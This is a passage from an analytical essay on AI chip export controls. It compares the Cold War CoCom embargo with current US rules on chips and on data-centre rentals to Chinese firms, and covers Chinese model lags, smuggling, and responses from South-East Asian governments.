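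Chips remain important because developers need them to run many experiments in search of better algorithms, as well as for the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A chip control may therefore slow a rival's discoveries more than it slows any single training run.

### Denying a capability or keeping a lead

Algorithmic progress also helps the developers who have the most chips. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of falling compute requirements. The "access effect" lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The "performance effect" lets every developer do more with the compute it already has, so those with the most can still reach new capabilities first.

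Suppose a rival always has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses equally good algorithms, which improve sixfold a year. If neither side's compute grows, the rival reaches each level of capability about 15 months after the leader for as long as the control holds. If both sides' compute also grows fourfold a year, the total improvement is 24-fold a year, and the lag shrinks to about nine months. In both cases the control preserves a lead but doesn't deny the rival any particular capability for long.

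A government should judge a control by what it wants the control to achieve. If it fears that a hostile state will use AI to design a biological weapon, staying ahead offers little protection, because the danger begins once that state's AI is capable enough. The benefit of the control is then the extra time to prepare defences. If the aim is military or economic advantage, a lasting lead could be very valuable, but only if the leader can put its better models to use before the rival catches up. An army that takes five years to adopt a new system gains little from being nine months ahead. Even a short lead could matter more if the leader could use its models to speed up its own research and widen the gap.

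A lead can also lose its value when there is a natural limit to how well a task can be done. Once two countries' models can both read satellite images almost perfectly, the country with more compute gains little from reading them slightly better.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are currently only months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the strongest open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI found a longer gap in cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

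A three-month lag is hard to explain by compute alone. If developers could catch up only through better algorithms, and those algorithms reduced the compute needed sixfold each year, the lag would correspond to a compute disadvantage of only about 1.6 times (6 to the power of a quarter). Either Chinese developers have far more usable compute than the controls are supposed to allow, or they are making up for a shortage in other ways.

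Chinese companies bought large numbers of Nvidia chips before export controls tightened, including chips designed to comply with the controls, and some have since used smuggled or rented ones. They can also copy part of a leader's progress through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. This saves much of the work of discovery, but it requires a stronger model to copy, so it is more useful for following closely than for overtaking. Benchmarks may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can tune their models for well-known tests, and comparisons with public models leave out any models the leading companies keep for internal use.

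The lag of open-weight models is also an unreliable measure of the effect of export controls. Raschka put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the closed frontier, twice as far behind as Kimi, although no export rule limits Amazon's access to chips in the United States. Talent, strategy and a company's willingness to publish its best work evidently matter too. Estimating what the controls have achieved would require knowing how good Chinese models would have been without them, and they might have been ahead.

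Any chip shortage should be easier to see in how much AI Chinese companies can supply than in the quality of their best model. A developer can concentrate its chips on one training run and produce a model close to the frontier, but it cannot meanwhile use them to serve hundreds of millions of users or run thousands of experiments, and benchmark scores do not measure its capacity to do either.

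## Whether control can work through a few firms and without broad agreement

A chip control preserves a lead only while the important suppliers keep refusing to sell. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that CoCom is the right precedent for this problem and a discouraging one. Its members faced a common military threat and traded little with the enemy. Even so, their control list kept growing, the Soviet Union obtained much of what it wanted, and the allies quarrelled. Lind and Mastanduno expect all three problems to be worse with China.

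### Why control lists grow

CoCom's members wanted a short list of controlled goods, but the distinction between military and civilian technology kept changing. In 1976 the Bucy Report, an influential American study, argued that the know-how to make a product mattered more than the product. It favoured controls even on commercial computers, on the grounds that using them added to Soviet "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers sold in ordinary shops.

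Politics also lengthened the list. Presidents Carter and Reagan used export controls to punish the Soviet Union for putting dissidents on trial and for invading Afghanistan, and the United States restricted goods that CoCom allowed, such as oil and gas exploration equipment. After Soviet units invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory with Western machinery, members of Congress attacked the sale of that machinery, and officials learned that it was safer to refuse a sale than to approve it.

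The Biden administration promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. A year after its first chip rules, it extended licensing requirements to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian firms share technology with the armed forces, gives American officials a reason to treat almost any capable Chinese company as a military supplier.

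Since Lind and Mastanduno published their article in September 2025, the United States has both loosened and tightened its controls. It has licensed exports of the H200 to China and extended its rules to overseas data centres. CoCom was similarly inconsistent, with its members requesting thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s.

### How the Soviet Union got the goods, and why they helped so little

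In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were stealing it around the world, often using bribed customs officials and dummy companies. The US Defense Department, using documents from a Soviet defector, calculated that these efforts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

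Some suppliers broke the controls knowingly. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's state-owned Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused earlier requests but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. Galeev and Sastry add in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the Norwegian trade ministry listed the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, while the Japanese ministry registered the machines as older models that CoCom did not control. The suppliers kept tuning the software at Soviet sites until 1984, and American analysts discovered the propellers only in 1987.

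Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet economy held back Soviet technology more than the embargo did. Factory managers had production quotas, and installing a new process could make them miss those quotas. Engineers who copied a Western plant usually finished after the West had adopted newer technology. In one chemical works, the managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify using both hands and turning the valve anticlockwise three times. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that a truck factory, the state tourism operator and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer.

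If they are right, CoCom has received credit for a weakness it did not cause, and a similar embargo would achieve less against a country that makes good use of what it obtains. China looks like such a country. It learned from foreign firms and now dominates world production of solar panels and batteries. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, has moved from Huawei's 7-nanometre processor to 5-nanometre chips, though with a much smaller share of usable chips than TSMC. But there is waste in China too, where companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently.

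Like James Lewis, Lind and Mastanduno suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation. Their main example in AI is DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 rivalled American models, although the company reportedly trained it on far fewer and weaker chips. This shows that a good team can work around a shortage, but it might have done better with more chips. The argument is stronger for chipmaking, because Chinese chip firms gain customers whenever Nvidia cannot sell in China.

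### Whether CoCom bought time

Others have judged the embargo more favorably. The economist Philip Hanson concluded in 1981 that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development, because it helped delay progress. Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes".

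None of this evidence is strong. Mountain was assessing a programme he had directed, and his estimate is hard to reconcile with the department's later figure of 10–12 years for roughly the same period. Galeev and Sastry give little argument for their verdict, and later describe CoCom's results as possibly "mixed" even under ideal conditions. No one knows how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without the embargo.

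The two readings also rest on different standards. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite CoCom. But CoCom may well have delayed particular weapons, and by the Defense Department's own figures the United States was still four to six years ahead after a decade of large-scale theft. A lead of that length gives an army time to put new technology into service. The gap between American and Chinese AI models is a matter of months, so a delay would have to be much longer relative to that gap to be as useful.

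### Allies with less to fear and more to lose

Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded 10% of CoCom members' total trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, all of which are part of the chip supply chain. Supplier countries also have different security concerns about China. Japan has a territorial dispute with it, the Netherlands faces no direct threat from it, and South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking it.

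CoCom's members quarrelled even with so little trade at stake. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline. Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their firms to ignore the American embargo and fulfil their contracts.

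Today's suppliers have no committee that decides for all of them. Washington usually announces a control first and then negotiates with each partner, which gives Chinese buyers months to stockpile. South Korean chip firms have cut their exports to China to comply with American rules, though as of August 2025 South Korea had passed no such law itself. Some former officials want to revive CoCom, but Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. They argue that a formal body would force governments to choose openly between the United States and China, and that some would refuse to join.

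### How an American rule reaches a foreign factory

The main reply to this pessimism is that the United States no longer needs a body like CoCom. CoCom had 17 members by the end, each with its own manufacturers, whereas advanced AI chips depend on a few firms, chiefly ASML for lithography machines, TSMC for manufacturing and Nvidia for design. American law can restrict sales by all three through extraterritorial controls, which apply to foreign companies.

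Suppose TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. The chip contains no American parts and never enters the United States, but TSMC made it with American machines, and engineers laid out its circuits with American software. Under the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, the United States treats such a chip as a product of American technology, so TSMC needs an American licence to deliver it. If TSMC ignored the rule, Washington could stop American firms from supplying the tools, software and servicing that its factories need.

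A separate provision covers foreign goods with American content, but normally exempts those with only a small share. In 2023 the United States reduced the exempt share to zero for advanced lithography machines. Under the December 2024 rules, a single American chip can bring foreign chipmaking equipment under American jurisdiction.

This power is greater than any Washington had in 1982, because almost no chip factory can operate without American technology. But Washington still needs allies. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands had agreed to limit its exports only "under significant duress". When Washington later criticised ASML for selling China its older lithography machines, which SMIC went on to use for advanced chips, the Dutch government stayed out of the matter.

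Controls that rely on the three firms can also be evaded. Galeev and Sastry say that TSMC may have made millions of controlled AI chips for Huawei despite the restrictions. A chipmaker cannot always tell who is behind an order. In November 2026 the United States therefore narrowed the ways a chipmaker can rebut the presumption that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip, as Morrison Foerster explain.

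### What control through a few firms costs

A firm at a chokepoint loses sales when it complies. The chairman of the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix has said that "we won't be able to recover" from giving up the Chinese market. The Biden administration granted SK Hynix, Samsung and TSMC waivers to keep supplying their factories in China, which eased relations with allies but weakened the control. American firms also want sales. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) said American technology executives were likely to press for more leniency for their companies in China.

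Foreign manufacturers can also redesign their products to avoid American parts. After the United States tightened its satellite rules, American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. Redesign would be much harder for chip factories, which would have to replace American machines and design software together, but each new extraterritorial rule gives them more reason to try.

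China can retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. It supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and has repeatedly restricted exports of these minerals in response to American controls. It has also threatened to cut off South Korean companies that use Chinese rare earths in equipment for American military contractors.

China's controls on minerals have already changed American policy. The Trump administration reportedly lifted its short-lived 2025 ban on H20 sales, along with one on American chip-design software, in exchange for looser mineral controls. CoCom's European members had objected to using the embargo as a bargaining tool, and their objection applies here too. If Washington may trade a control away within months, a Dutch or Japanese company has little reason to give up a customer to comply with it.

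### Chips that China can use without importing them

A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Malaysia by sending only data across the border, whereas a milling machine in Norway could not cut propellers in Leningrad. Chinese firms have rented computing power in South-East Asia for this reason. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of the region's data-centre capacity at between 32% and 63%. This range is so wide that it mainly shows how little outsiders know about who the customers are.

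The American rule of November 19, 2026 is the first serious attempt to control this trade. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a combined total processing performance above 12 million, at one site or at several that work together as one. An H200 has a rating of 15,832:

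12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can offer its Chinese customers up to 757 H200s without a licence. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, repeating GPT-4's training on all 757 would take about two years. The limit is an obstacle to training, which needs many closely connected chips. It is less of an obstacle to running a finished model, because separate data centres can serve different users.

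Export law governs goods, so the rule requires a licence for the chips, not for renting out their computing power. The rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre in Johor takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, it needs a licence at that point, and centres that already have such customers must obtain one within 90 days. This gives Washington leverage that CoCom lacked, since CoCom could not shut off a milling machine once it reached the Soviet Union. Washington loses that leverage if a buyer turns to smuggled or Chinese-made chips.

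The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app displays. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But a company can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model. Someone therefore has to verify how the customer uses the chips, and the civilian limits on computers failed in the 1990s because such use was hard to verify.

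The second part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Under CoCom, American firms often lost business to European competitors because American rules were strict, but Garekar (2026) points out in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that this exemption favours American cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft over local ones.

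### What smuggling and renting have supplied

Journalists reported in 2025 that smugglers brought about $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China during the first months of the second Trump administration. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 33,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster. A smuggler can carry a few in a shoebox. American officials told researchers that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company in days, while investigators may need years to expose it.

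Renting and smuggling often involve the same firms. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across South-East Asia. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which it denies. On November 24 the United States added Megaspeed and six related entities to its trade blacklist, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026).

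In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports the accusation and adds that Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Kratsios said this broke American export rules, but Garekar writes that renting such chips to Chinese firms was legal until November, and lawyers still dispute the status of earlier deals.

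Moonshot reportedly expects the loss of rented chips to slow its work. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the interval between Moonshot's major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if the company lost access to overseas computing power. A second Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now have to wait until 2027. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation.

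The sources are anonymous, and their forecast for Moonshot assumes a complete cut-off, but the rule lets officials approve licences case by case. Still, the report is some of the best available evidence that chip controls can slow a leading Chinese developer. It also suggests that the earlier controls achieved less than they might have because developers could still rent computing power. Chinese developers also continue to adapt. Z.AI released a smaller model that month and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size.

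### How other governments responded

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply with the American rule, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said Malaysia would ask Washington to clarify the rule and had received no evidence that tenants were re-exporting chips. After Megaspeed was blacklisted, his ministry had data centres told not to serve the seven entities. Singapore said it was studying the rule and did not condone companies that used Singapore to evade other countries' laws, but complained that American agencies had given its smuggling investigation little help.

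Compliance may be expensive. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the region's signed future capacity "may not happen". The Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips, so the rule could still become part of a bargain, as the H20 ban did.

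Malaysia and Singapore reacted very differently from the European governments of 1982, which ordered their firms to defy Washington. European industry could complete the pipeline, but a data centre in Johor has no comparable replacement for Nvidia's chips. Extraterritorial control can work without broad agreement as long as buyers lack such a replacement. Huawei's AI chips are the most likely alternative, and in May 2025 the Trump administration was already calling for worldwide restrictions on their use.
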